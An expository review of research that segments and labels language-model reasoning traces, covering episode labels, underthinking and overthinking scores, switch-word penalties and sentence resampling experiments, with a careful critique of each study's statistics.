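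They call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat". They scale each label separately, so the curves show when a label is most common but not how much of the trace it fills. For example, Verify can rise steadily and still fill far less of the trace than Implement.

An average curve also can't show that a typical trace passes through the three phases in order. A model that alternated between calculating and checking throughout, with slightly more checking each time, would produce much the same curve.

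The researchers compared seven areas of mathematics and concluded that the pattern isn't an artifact of averaging over different kinds of problem. But they compared how much text falls under each label, not when it appears. Monitor also accounts for 4.9% to 13.0% of tokens in this comparison, although no model in the main results goes much above 3%, so the two sets of figures must have a different basis.

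To study order more directly, they searched for short sequences of labels that distinguish one group of texts from another. They used mutual information, which measures how much the presence of a sequence reveals about the source of a text. Explore followed by Monitor was the best sign that a text came from a reasoning trace rather than from a final answer or a model without reasoning. Part of this result may reflect length, because a sequence counts as present if it occurs even once, and a trace of 10,000 tokens has far more chances to contain it than an answer of 1,000. Counting occurrences per thousand tokens would separate the effect of length from a difference in how often the sequence is used.

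### Episodes and correct answers

The correctness study used 500 traces from five open reasoning models. Li, Fan and colleagues described each trace with more than 70 numbers, including its length, the share of tokens under each label, and how often a sentence with one label came directly before a sentence with another. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from a weighted sum of these numbers. A Lasso penalty pushes the weights of the less useful numbers to zero.

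| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explore followed by Monitor | +0.41 |
| Explore followed by Analyze | +0.31 |
| Monitor followed by Analyze | +0.28 |
| Share of tokens in Explore | −0.54 |
| Explore followed by Verify | −0.45 |
| Explore followed by Answer | −0.41 |
| Total number of tokens | −0.36 |

The researchers put all the features on a common scale, so each weight gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation with the other features held constant. For Explore followed by Monitor, that increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.41, or about 1.5. For the share of tokens in Explore, it multiplies the odds by about 0.58.

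Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that in successful traces, a tentative idea tends to be followed by reflection or new analysis, while unsuccessful traces tend to contain continued exploring or an answer given too early. This would fit Schoenfeld's account of students who never reconsider their first choice. But other explanations also fit the regression weights. Hard problems probably lead to both more exploring and more wrong answers, and the regression doesn't include difficulty. It also doesn't include which model wrote the trace, so a habit of the most accurate model could look like a cause of accuracy.

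There are also statistical reasons for caution. The 500 traces cover at most 100 different problems, and the researchers don't report how well the regression predicts correctness on traces it was not fitted to. Fifty features kept a nonzero weight, and with so many that overlap, individual weights could change considerably in another sample.

The negative weight for Explore followed by Verify is especially hard to interpret. Li, Fan and colleagues read this sequence as the model checking an idea before developing it. Their guidebook also puts remarks such as "But this seems to contradict..." under Verify, so the sequence can also mean that the model tried an idea and correctly noticed that it failed, which happens more often on hard problems.

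Even perfectly accurate labels can't show which explanation is right, because that would require intervening on the traces themselves. Li, Fan and colleagues call their study diagnostic but also suggest that training could improve reasoning by encouraging these patterns, though the regression alone gives little reason to expect that.

### What shorter traces leave out

Labels can also help explain what changes when a model learns to write less. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs with three versions that other groups had trained to be more efficient. L1 was trained to keep to a length the user sets, ThinkPrune was trained under a token limit, and Arora and Zanette's model (A&Z) was trained with a reward for shorter correct responses. The table gives the percentage of tokens under each label.

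| Version | Average tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Read and Answer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 17.9 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| A&Z | 5,312 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

L1 and ThinkPrune cut Analyze and Verify more than the rest of the text, while A&Z stays closer to the original. Li, Fan and colleagues also say that L1 and ThinkPrune shift the balance towards Implement, but Implement's share hardly changes in L1. Read and Answer grow the most there. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since a model has to take in the question and state a result even in a very short response.

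They also report that L1 loses many loops in which the model analyses, verifies and analyses again. The score for the most distinctive lost sequence is 0.38 for L1, 0.15 for ThinkPrune and 0.10 for A&Z. L1 also shortens traces the most and A&Z the least, and the score again depends on whether a sequence occurs at all. If a loop occurred at random about once every 2,500 tokens, it would appear in about 98% of traces as long as the original's and about 62% of traces as long as L1's, even if L1 had no special tendency to drop it.

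*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels to study a different way of shortening traces. Its method, ConfSFT, trains a model to predict how confident it is in its current answer at points along its own traces. The training target doesn't include length, but four models produced 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across five benchmarks, and their average accuracy changed by about one point or less.

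To find out what had disappeared, they needed labels for many new traces. They trained BERT on 102,000 sentences from the ThinkARM data to assign one of the eight labels to each sentence, using that sentence and the one before it as input. When tested on another 18,000 sentences, it reached a kappa of 0.75.

That kappa measures agreement with ThinkARM's automatic labels, not with human labels, so any bias in GPT-5's labelling carries over to BERT. The test is also fairly easy because the researchers drew sentences at random, so neighbouring sentences from one trace could be split between the training set and the test set. Performance on traces from new models may be lower. These errors matter less when researchers use the classifier to compare a model before and after training, as long as the training doesn't change how the model phrases things.

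Hosseini and colleagues labelled 16 responses to each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and summarised the change in each model with one number:

D = ½ × the sum, over the eight labels, of |share after training − share before training|

If Verify falls by five percentage points, Implement rises by five and nothing else changes, D is 0.05. Applying the formula to the ThinkARM table of shortened models gives about 0.14 for L1, 0.12 for ThinkPrune and 0.06 for A&Z.

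ConfSFT changed the shares only slightly, while L1, ThinkPrune and a method called On-Policy SFT shifted much more of the text between labels. Modest shortening alone doesn't explain the small change. If a 10,000-token trace with 1,100 tokens in Verify lost 1,000 of those tokens and nothing else, D would be about 0.10. On-Policy SFT is a fairer comparison than L1, which shortens traces much more. On Qwen3-4B, On-Policy SFT cut the AIME 2025 traces by 14.0%, against 14.3% for ConfSFT, and accuracy was the same.

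Stable shares mean that each kind of sentence was cut by a similar proportion. All checks have the same label, so the shares can't show whether the ones that disappeared were useful or repetitive. The evidence so far also comes from a small group of researchers. Chenrui Fan is an author of this study and both earlier ones.

### A sentence is not a stretch of activity

Schoenfeld's episodes last for minutes, while a sentence in the ThinkARM data averages about 20 tokens. Joining neighbouring sentences with the same label still produces units shorter than his episodes. In the human labels for the SAT responses, the sentence after an Implement sentence was also Implement 63% of the time, so the average run of Implement sentences is 1 / (1 − 0.63), or 2.7 sentences. The average run is about 2 sentences for Verify and about 1.2 for Plan. The average response has 81 sentences and would change label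 more than 40 times.

Few of these changes can be the major decisions that interested Schoenfeld. Counting all the changes together combines reconsidering the whole approach with confirming a sum mid-calculation, because both can be labelled as a change from Implement to Verify.

The meaning of Explore also changes at this scale. Under the ThinkARM guidebook, a sentence like "Maybe we can try..." is Explore, but the calculation that follows is Implement, even if the model is still trying something out. Schoenfeld's two students spent twenty minutes on a computation they had chosen without a plan, and ThinkARM would probably label most of that work Implement. R1's 9% for Explore therefore measures how often it proposes tentative ideas, not how much of the trace it spends pursuing them.

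Another problem is that a sentence can fit two labels. Sentence 7 of the invented trace is "Wait, the question excludes numbers divisible by both, and 46 still includes those 6." The guidebook would put a remark like "Wait, the problem says..." under Read, but the second half of the sentence finds an error, which belongs under Verify. An annotator has to choose one, and choosing Read gives the sentence that prompts the correction the same label as a restatement of the question.

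The paragraph labels in the SAT corpus avoid some of these difficulties, because a calculation inside a long check can still belong to Verify. But these paragraphs average only 3.4 sentences, and their boundaries come from R1's formatting. Li, Fan and colleagues say they chose sentences for scale and simplicity, and they don't claim that sentences are the better unit.

### A trace is not a think-aloud protocol

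In a think-aloud study, people report what they are thinking as they work. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning traces are even better suited to this kind of analysis, because the model writes out its moves from one episode to the next. The trace is also part of the reasoning process, since the model uses its earlier text as input when it continues. But training mainly rewards correct answers rather than accurate accounts of how the model reached them, so the text may leave out steps or describe checks that have no effect.

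Belkhiter and colleagues interrupted models and found that the right answer is often available long before a trace ends. Hosseini and colleagues used the same technique on AIME 2024 problems, stopping one model each time it was about to write "Wait". After its confidence first reached 0.95, the model continued for a median of 1,766 more tokens, and further reasoning at high confidence improved accuracy little on average. An annotator could correctly label a sentence in this part of the trace Verify because it reads like a check, even though the answer was already settled.

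When a model's trace is hidden, researchers can label only its visible answer. In the visible answers of o3-mini, Explore accounts for 1% of tokens, about the same as in Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. Li, Fan and colleagues found that the final answers of open reasoning models also contain few of the loops that fill their traces. An answer therefore looks much the same whether or not the model explored before writing it, so we can't infer from o3-mini's 1% how much it explores in its hidden trace.

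## Counting thoughts at words such as "wait" and "alternatively"

Other studies divide traces into thoughts, one for each approach, to judge whether the model switched too soon or carried on too long. Sentence labels don't show how long a model pursues an idea.

### How a trace becomes a list of thoughts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argue that reasoning models often abandon a promising approach before it can succeed, which they call underthinking. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, on hard mathematics and science questions. Their procedure had three stages:

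1. They read traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and collected expressions that signal a change of approach.
2. Llama-3.3-70B searched each response for these expressions and decided whether each one marked a real change or was only a habit of style. Only the real changes became boundaries.
3. Two models trained on R1's outputs read each thought, along with the problem and the right answer, and judged whether it could lead to that answer. If either model gave its top confidence score, the thought counted as correct.

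A "correct" thought is therefore one that another model judged it could finish, and access to the answer may have made the judges too lenient. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the judges on the last thoughts of 90 responses, where the final answer showed whether the thought was right. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones.

An 18% error rate on incorrect thoughts adds up when a trace contains many of them. If the errors were independent, a response with six incorrect thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges marked as correct. The paper reports that over 70% of wrong responses contain a correct thought, so judging errors could account for much of this result. Errors probably cluster on particular problems, which would lower the chance, but the finding should still be checked with a stricter judge.

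### The underthinking score

The score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

Underthinking = the mean, over wrong responses, of 1 − (tokens to the end of the first correct thought) / (all tokens)

If a wrong response has 5,000 tokens and its first correct thought ends at token 1,500, it scores 1 − 1,500/5,000 = 0.7. In an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, the first of 25 thoughts was correct and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the response scored about 0.95.

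A wrong response with no correct thought scores 0, because Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of understanding. A low score can mean either that the model stayed with its correct thoughts or that it produced none. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 0.37 and QwQ-32B-Preview 0.65. R1 answered 22 of the 30 problems correctly, so its score is based on only eight wrong responses.

The judges' errors also push the score up. Suppose a response has 25 equally long thoughts, all useless. If the judges made independent errors at the measured rate, they would pass one of the first few thoughts by mistake, and the response would score 0.78 on average.

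### More switching in wrong answers

The paper's best-known result is that wrong responses contained 418% more thought switches than correct ones. But wrong responses also contained 225% more tokens, which gave them more room for switches. These figures imply that wrong responses had only about 60% more switches per thousand tokens.

Difficulty could explain some of the remaining gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models use more thoughts on harder MATH500 problems, and models also get more of the hard problems wrong. This can create a gap even if switching does no harm. In an invented example, a model uses 3 thoughts on each of 100 easy problems and gets 90 right, then uses 15 thoughts on each of 100 hard problems and gets 30 right. Its correct responses average 6 thoughts and its wrong ones 13.5, even though right and wrong responses within each set have the same number of thoughts.

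Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would remove this effect. Even then, a model might switch thoughts more often because an attempt is already going badly.

### What the marker words mark

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* includes a trace for a grade-school question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and "half that much" white. R1 soon works out the answer, 3 bolts. It then writes "Wait", rereads the phrase, and asks whether it could mean something else. After "Alternatively", it considers and rejects one more reading. A program that cuts at every marker would count several thoughts here, although the calculation never changes. Two steps that begin with "alternatively" can also have very different effects on the answer.

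"Wait" is just as ambiguous. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability a model gives to the answer and looks for the point where that probability jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually introduces a check. Those before the jump include "Wait, that's interesting", where the model builds on its current approach instead of leaving it.

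Marker lists also reflect the word choices of particular models. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) introduces NoWait, which stops a model from writing reflection words. NoWait's word list comes from 32 runs of one model, QwQ-32B, on AIME 2025. The version of the list in *ThinkBrake* (2025) includes "but", "however" and "check", which often appear in reasoning that doesn't change direction.

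R1's habits may come partly from its training data, since human annotators corrected some of the traces used to train it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that Qwen3 reasons in a similar way to R1, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss reasons very differently. A list of marker words made from QwQ or R1 could therefore miss many of gpt-oss's changes of approach, so a lower count wouldn't mean that gpt-oss switches less.

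These problems matter less when markers are used only to choose when to run a test. *ThinkBrake* describes the DEER method, which pauses at markers, prompts the model for a trial answer and stops the trace if the model is confident enough. If a "wait" is only a stylistic habit, DEER makes one unnecessary check and the trace continues.

### Penalising the switch words

To test whether switching causes errors, researchers have to change how much a model switches and compare results on the same problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues did this with a method called TIP. A model scores every possible token before choosing one, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. TIP subtracts a fixed penalty from the scores of switch words such as "alternatively" during the first part of each thought.

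The researchers chose a penalty of 3 over the first 600 tokens. Subtracting 3 from a word's score multiplies its odds by e^−3, or about 0.05, so a switch word with a 30% probability falls to about 2%. The model can still switch, but it rarely does so early in a thought.

| Model and test | Accuracy without TIP | Accuracy with TIP | Switch words without TIP | Switch words with TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
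| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Problem difficulty can't explain these gains, because each model answered the same problems with and without the penalty. With 32 responses to each problem, chance is also unlikely to explain QwQ-32B-Preview's gain of 5.8 points on AIME 2024. It could easily explain R1's gain of one point.

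But the table gives little evidence that fewer switches lead to more correct answers. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switch words, about 14%. R1 wrote 59% fewer switch words and improved by one point at most. Perhaps only a few early switches do harm, or the penalty helps in some other way. Penalising equally common words unrelated to switching would help separate these explanations.

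Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt telling R1 to complete every idea. It reduced the number of switch words only from 13.8 to 12.0, and accuracy was 72.4%.

### SmartSwitch

A general penalty discourages good switches as well as bad ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to block only the bad ones. When the model writes a switch word, a process reward model scores the thought it has just left. If the score is above 0.70, the program deletes the switch, adds a prompt to work more on the idea because it seems promising, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem.

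Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. In the researchers' own test of TIP, the smaller model scored 31.3%. The gains nearly vanish when the threshold moves by 0.01. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for four thresholds; the first four models are versions of Qwen trained on R1's outputs.

| Threshold | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | QwQ-32B |
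|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9 | 55.5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| 0.68 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.69 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.70 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| 0.71 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 |

Of the 15 results at the other three thresholds, 10 are worse than no intervention. Few thoughts can have scores between 0.70 and 0.71, so moving the threshold between them should make little difference if the method works as described. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that choosing the right threshold is crucial, but because the results peak at the same value in all five models, it seems more likely that the threshold was chosen to fit these 30 problems.

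The figures may also rest on fewer runs than the paper states. It describes each accuracy as an average over 32 responses per problem, and such an average could take almost any value. Yet all ten main SmartSwitch results on AIME 2024 and 2025 correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, as the result of a single run would. If they did come from single runs, the 1.5B model's gain on AIME 2024 would be about three problems.

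One control in the study adds the prompt at every switch, up to the same limit of three. The 1.5B model then scored 18.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 20.0% without intervention and 36.7% with SmartSwitch. This suggests that the prompt alone doesn't help. But the control probably used its three interventions on the first three switches, while SmartSwitch could intervene later, so the two also differ in timing.

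The choice of unit also affected the results. SmartSwitch cuts at switch words and divides any thought longer than 200 tokens at paragraph breaks. When DeepSeek-V3 divided the text instead, the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 23.3%. DeepSeek-V3's units weren't necessarily worse, because the reward model may score them differently and they may need another threshold. Zhang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their cuts miss changes of approach that have no explicit marker.

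They measure underthinking by counting the thoughts shorter than a set length, such as 100 tokens. This count is easier to calculate than the score of Wang, Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't measure whether a thought was promising, so it includes bad ideas that a model drops after two sentences.

### Cutting at answers to measure overthinking

The opposite complaint is that models continue after they have solved the problem. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) called this overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They used Llama-3.3-70B to divide responses into "solutions", each containing an explicit answer. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, the first of which took only 39 tokens.

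Among responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. Chen, Xu and colleagues summarise this with a score called outcome efficiency:

Outcome efficiency = the mean, over all responses, of (tokens to the first correct answer) / (all tokens)

A response with no correct answer scores 0. The 2 + 3 example scores 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH500, the average was 52.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 51.0% for R1. A model that writes only one solution scores exactly its accuracy, so Llama-3.3-70B gets 75.4%, well above QwQ, even though QwQ answers 93.0% of these problems correctly. The score also treats every later check as waste, even though the first answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

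The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that QwQ and R1 produce more thoughts on harder MATH500 problems, while Chen, Xu and colleagues found that the same models produce fewer solutions. From the two easiest levels to the two hardest, the average number of solutions falls from 3.7 to 3.0 for QwQ and from 4.6 to 3.9 for R1. These findings can both be true, because a model can try many approaches to a hard problem without reaching an answer, and check its answer to an easy one several times.

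*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) splits responses to 422 very easy questions in a similar way. Small models without long reasoning had answered every question correctly 30 times out of 30. The 28 reasoning models wrote 13.8 times as many tokens on average, and some of the smaller ones still made mistakes. The smallest model trained on R1's outputs answered 81.5% correctly.

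DeepSeek-V3 cut each trace wherever the model reached the right answer. The first solutions had similar lengths across models, so the large differences in total length came mostly from later repetition. In one trace, the model found the right answer and then lost it through excessive checking.

The two ways of cutting at answers can treat an error differently. The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 gives the wrong answer, 46, in sentence 6 and the right one, 40, in sentences 8 and 9. Chen, Xu and colleagues' rule groups sentences 1 to 6 into one solution and 7 to 8 into the next. Zhang, Nie and colleagues' rule makes the first cut after sentence 8, so the error and its correction fall in the same unit. This second rule also requires knowing the right answer before cutting.

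*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) first defines overthinking by total length, which doesn't require dividing traces into thoughts. This definition is simple, but length alone can't show which part of a trace was unnecessary.

### Training on shortened traces

Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested their units by training QwQ-32B-Preview on pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid. The response to avoid was always the longest of ten attempts, while the preferred response varied. The table gives the MATH500 results for one training method, SimPO.

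| Preferred response | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 93.0 | 2,408 |
| Shortest correct response, uncut | 92.4 | 1,872 |
| Cut after the first correct solution | 91.0 | 1,016 |
| Cut after the second correct solution | 92.8 | 1,331 |

This is stronger evidence than the count of solutions, because the researchers changed what the model learned from and measured what it then wrote. The second row controls for the general effect of preferring short responses. Cutting after the second correct solution reduced the tokens by a further 29% without lowering accuracy. Solutions can therefore provide a training signal, at least when the right answer is known.

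The results also suggest that some repetition is worth keeping. The model that learned to stop after one correct solution scored 1.8 points lower than the one that kept a second solution, a difference of only nine problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the model that kept a second solution wrote 46% fewer tokens than the original and got one fewer problem right out of 30, but 30 problems are too few to show whether accuracy falls on hard problems.

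### Reasoning cycles in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* divides traces into larger units, because its researchers found that R1's line breaks don't consistently match its thoughts. They describe four stages:

1. In the problem definition, R1 restates what it has to find.
2. In the "bloom" cycle, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer.
3. In each reconstruction cycle, it reconsiders that work, often after "Wait" or "Alternatively", and may reach a new answer.
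4. In the final decision, it expresses confidence and gives its answer.

GPT-4o labelled 400 traces from four kinds of task, and the researchers inspected its labels. The bloom cycle was usually the longest. Most later cycles were shorter, with an occasional long one. The tasks differed mainly in the time spent on reconstruction.

The researchers divide the reconstruction cycles into three kinds that a simple count of thoughts would not distinguish. A "re-bloom" is a long cycle in which R1 follows a new approach to its end. Rumination is a short return to something R1 has already examined. In an abandonment, R1 drops a new approach before completing it.

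In one trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It found the right answer, 720, in its first cycle. It then got 240 in a re-bloom in cycle 2, returned to 240 in a later rumination, and got 480 in another re-bloom in cycle 20. Under the earlier definitions, everything after 720 is overthinking if R1 finally answers correctly and underthinking if it doesn't.

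The paper measures rumination by the share of five-word sequences that repeat and by vocabulary variety. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated more phrases and used a less varied vocabulary. Length probably explains part of this, because R1 writes more on hard problems and longer texts tend to repeat more phrases. Comparing passages of equal length would show how much of the increase in repetition is not due to length.

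### An answer from every thought

The seating trace suggests that the last answer in a trace isn't always the model's best. *Beyond the Last Answer* tests this with the marker-based pieces described earlier, which it calls subthoughts. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem first had a model write one complete trace, always choosing the most probable token. They then gave the same model the trace up to the end of each subthought, let it continue to an answer, and took the most frequent of these answers.

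They tried this with seven open models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The most frequent answer was usually at least as accurate as the original one, with gains of up to 13.33 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 points on the 2025 problems. With 30 problems in each set, these gains are four and three problems. Accuracy fell in two cases, by 6.66 and 3.33 points. The paper also says its experiments showed no case where the last answer was right and the most frequent one wrong, but accuracy could not have fallen without such cases.

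The answers varied less on problems that the model had solved correctly. Problem difficulty could explain this correlation too, but variation could still help to identify unreliable answers, even if it doesn't cause the errors.

The continuations show that the same model can reach a different answer from part of its own trace, but the accuracy gains could have other explanations. The method samples many answers and compares them with a single answer. A fair test would use the same compute to generate complete, independent traces and take their most frequent answer.

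The original trace also had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and each continuation could add up to 8,192 more. In the *SmartSwitch* experiments, two of the same models averaged about 14,100 and 16,900 tokens on AIME 2024. The limit therefore probably stopped many of the original traces before they reached an answer, and some of the gain may come from having more tokens to finish.

The study also doesn't show that cutting at "wait" and "alternatively" works better than cutting elsewhere. Continuing from the same number of evenly spaced points, with the same token limits, would test this.

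## Resampling experiments on single sentences

A direct way to test whether a sentence affects the answer is to remove it and let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this throughout 20 traces in *Thought Anchors*, compared the final answers, and called the sentences with an outsized effect "thought anchors". Each comparison keeps the problem and the earlier text the same, so the problem's difficulty can't explain a change in the answers, though it can explain many of the correlations between accuracy and labels or thought counts.

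### Why sentences

Bogdan and colleagues regard tokens as too fine a unit and paragraphs as too coarse. A sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. Its boundaries also often match the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide a trace. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bogdan and Macar add that sentences can be grouped into categories and compared, which wouldn't be possible with tokens.

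Resampling at each sentence also takes less compute than resampling at each token. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling at every token would have taken about 29 times as many rollouts. But the experiments use only sentences, so they can't show that sentences work better than other units.

### Eight kinds of sentence

The study sorts sentences by what they do in the reasoning. Its categories build on the six behaviours named in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025): initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking. GPT-4o labelled these behaviours in traces for 500 tasks. It could split a sentence that showed two behaviours or put several sentences under one label, so the labels determined where each unit began and ended.

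Venhoff and colleagues admit that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or marked one that wasn't there. In their published example, a riddle about a map, the marked-up text also differs in several places from the response printed above it, so GPT-4o may have altered the trace while copying it.

They then calculated a steering vector for each of four behaviours by subtracting the model's average internal activity overall from its average during that behaviour. Adding the backtracking vector while a model was writing made it backtrack more, and subtracting the vector made it backtrack less. This is evidence that the label corresponds to something in the model's computation, but it doesn't show whether any particular act of backtracking changes an answer.

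Bogdan and colleagues combined uncertainty and backtracking into one category and adapted the other categories to mathematics. Most examples below come from a trace in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need to find out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has" |
| Plan generation | "So, let's compute log₂(419,430)." |
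| Fact retrieval | "I know that 2^18 = 262,144" |
| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | "So, 66666 is equal to 419,430 in decimal." |
| Self checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is..." |

Active computation was the most common category, with 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval with 20.1%, plan generation with 15.5% and uncertainty management with 14.0%. GPT-4o assigned these labels too, and some are doubtful. For example, it labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although the sentence offers an explanation. When the model repeats a calculation to check it, most of the sentences count as active computation. Episode labels on single sentences have the same problem.

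### Forced answers

The main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model always solves a problem, replacing one sentence can hardly change the answer. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

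The first experiment used a method from earlier work. This method interrupts the model after each sentence, adds a phrase that introduces a final answer, and samples 100 answers. A sentence has high forced-answer importance if the answers sampled just after it differ greatly from those sampled just before it.

To measure the difference, they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the share of samples with answer a before the sentence and q(a) is the share after it, then

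D(p, q) = the sum, over all answers a, of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they become more different. Suppose 40% of the answers are 19 and 60% are 20 before a sentence, and 80% are 19 and 20% are 20 after it. The divergence is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

KL divergence is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model into an error can score as high as one that corrects it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) prefer advantage in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* for this reason and because KL divergence can grow when probability only moves between irrelevant answers.

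Active computation matters most by the forced-answer measure, as expected, because a model that has to answer at once can use only what is already in the text. A plan to convert a number, for example, doesn't supply the converted number. The method is useful for finding when an answer first becomes available, as in the experiments of Belkhiter and colleagues, but it can't measure how a plan affects the calculations that follow from it.

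### Letting the model continue

Rollouts avoid this problem because the model can carry out its plan before answering. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts starting just before it, where the model writes a new sentence in its place, and 100 starting just after it. They define the sentence's resampling importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets.

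The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, though, and a paraphrase gives little evidence of what would happen without the idea. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only rollouts in which the new sentence has a different meaning. A program turns both sentences into embeddings and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The new sentence counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences.

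An invented example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose the correct answer is 19 and 60 of the 100 replacements are paraphrases.

| Rollouts | Ending in 19 | Ending in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 80% | 20% |
| Replaced by a paraphrase (60 rollouts) | 80% | 20% |
| Replaced by a different idea (40 rollouts) | 20% | 80% |
| All 100 replacements together | 56% | 44% |

Resampling importance compares the first row with the last and gives 0.15. Counterfactual importance compares the first row with the third and gives 0.83. According to an appendix to *Thought Anchors*, resampling importance may be too high for sentences that keep producing similar replacements. In this example, the paraphrases make it too low.

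The filtered estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. If the true share of correct answers is 50%, an estimate from five rollouts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 rollouts.

Embeddings may also miss differences that matter in mathematics. If the model rewrites "6×65536=393216" with one wrong digit, the two sentences probably have very similar embeddings, so the filter would treat them as the same idea. It would then discard the rollouts that show how a calculation error affects the answer, which could make computation look less important than it is.

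### Plans and doubts move the answer

Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

The contrast with forced answers makes sense if calculations mostly follow from earlier choices. Once the trace contains a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will probably do the conversion even if a line of arithmetic is removed. The arithmetic may be essential to the answer and still have low counterfactual importance, because the model would write it again. The model has more alternatives at a planning sentence. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled plans and expressions of doubt, the replacements differed in meaning more often than replacements for calculations did.

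### The trace that turned at sentence 13

The trace about 66666 shows the difference between the two methods. This base-16 number has 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 binary digits. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the total is 19 rather than 20 because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero isn't written.

The model starts with the wrong answer. With the first sentence numbered 0, the trace goes as follows:

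1. In sentences 2 to 11, the model multiplies five digits by four and settles on 20.
2. In sentence 12, it says that it should check, either by converting the number or by looking for leading zeros.
3. In sentence 13, it suggests converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits the result needs.
4. In sentences 14 to 33, it does the conversion and gets 419,430.
5. In sentences 34 to 41, it notes that this lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so the number needs 19 bits.
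6. From sentence 42 on, it notices the conflict with 20, repeats the calculation and looks for an explanation.

The share of rollouts reaching the answer 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the jump because it hasn't converted anything yet.

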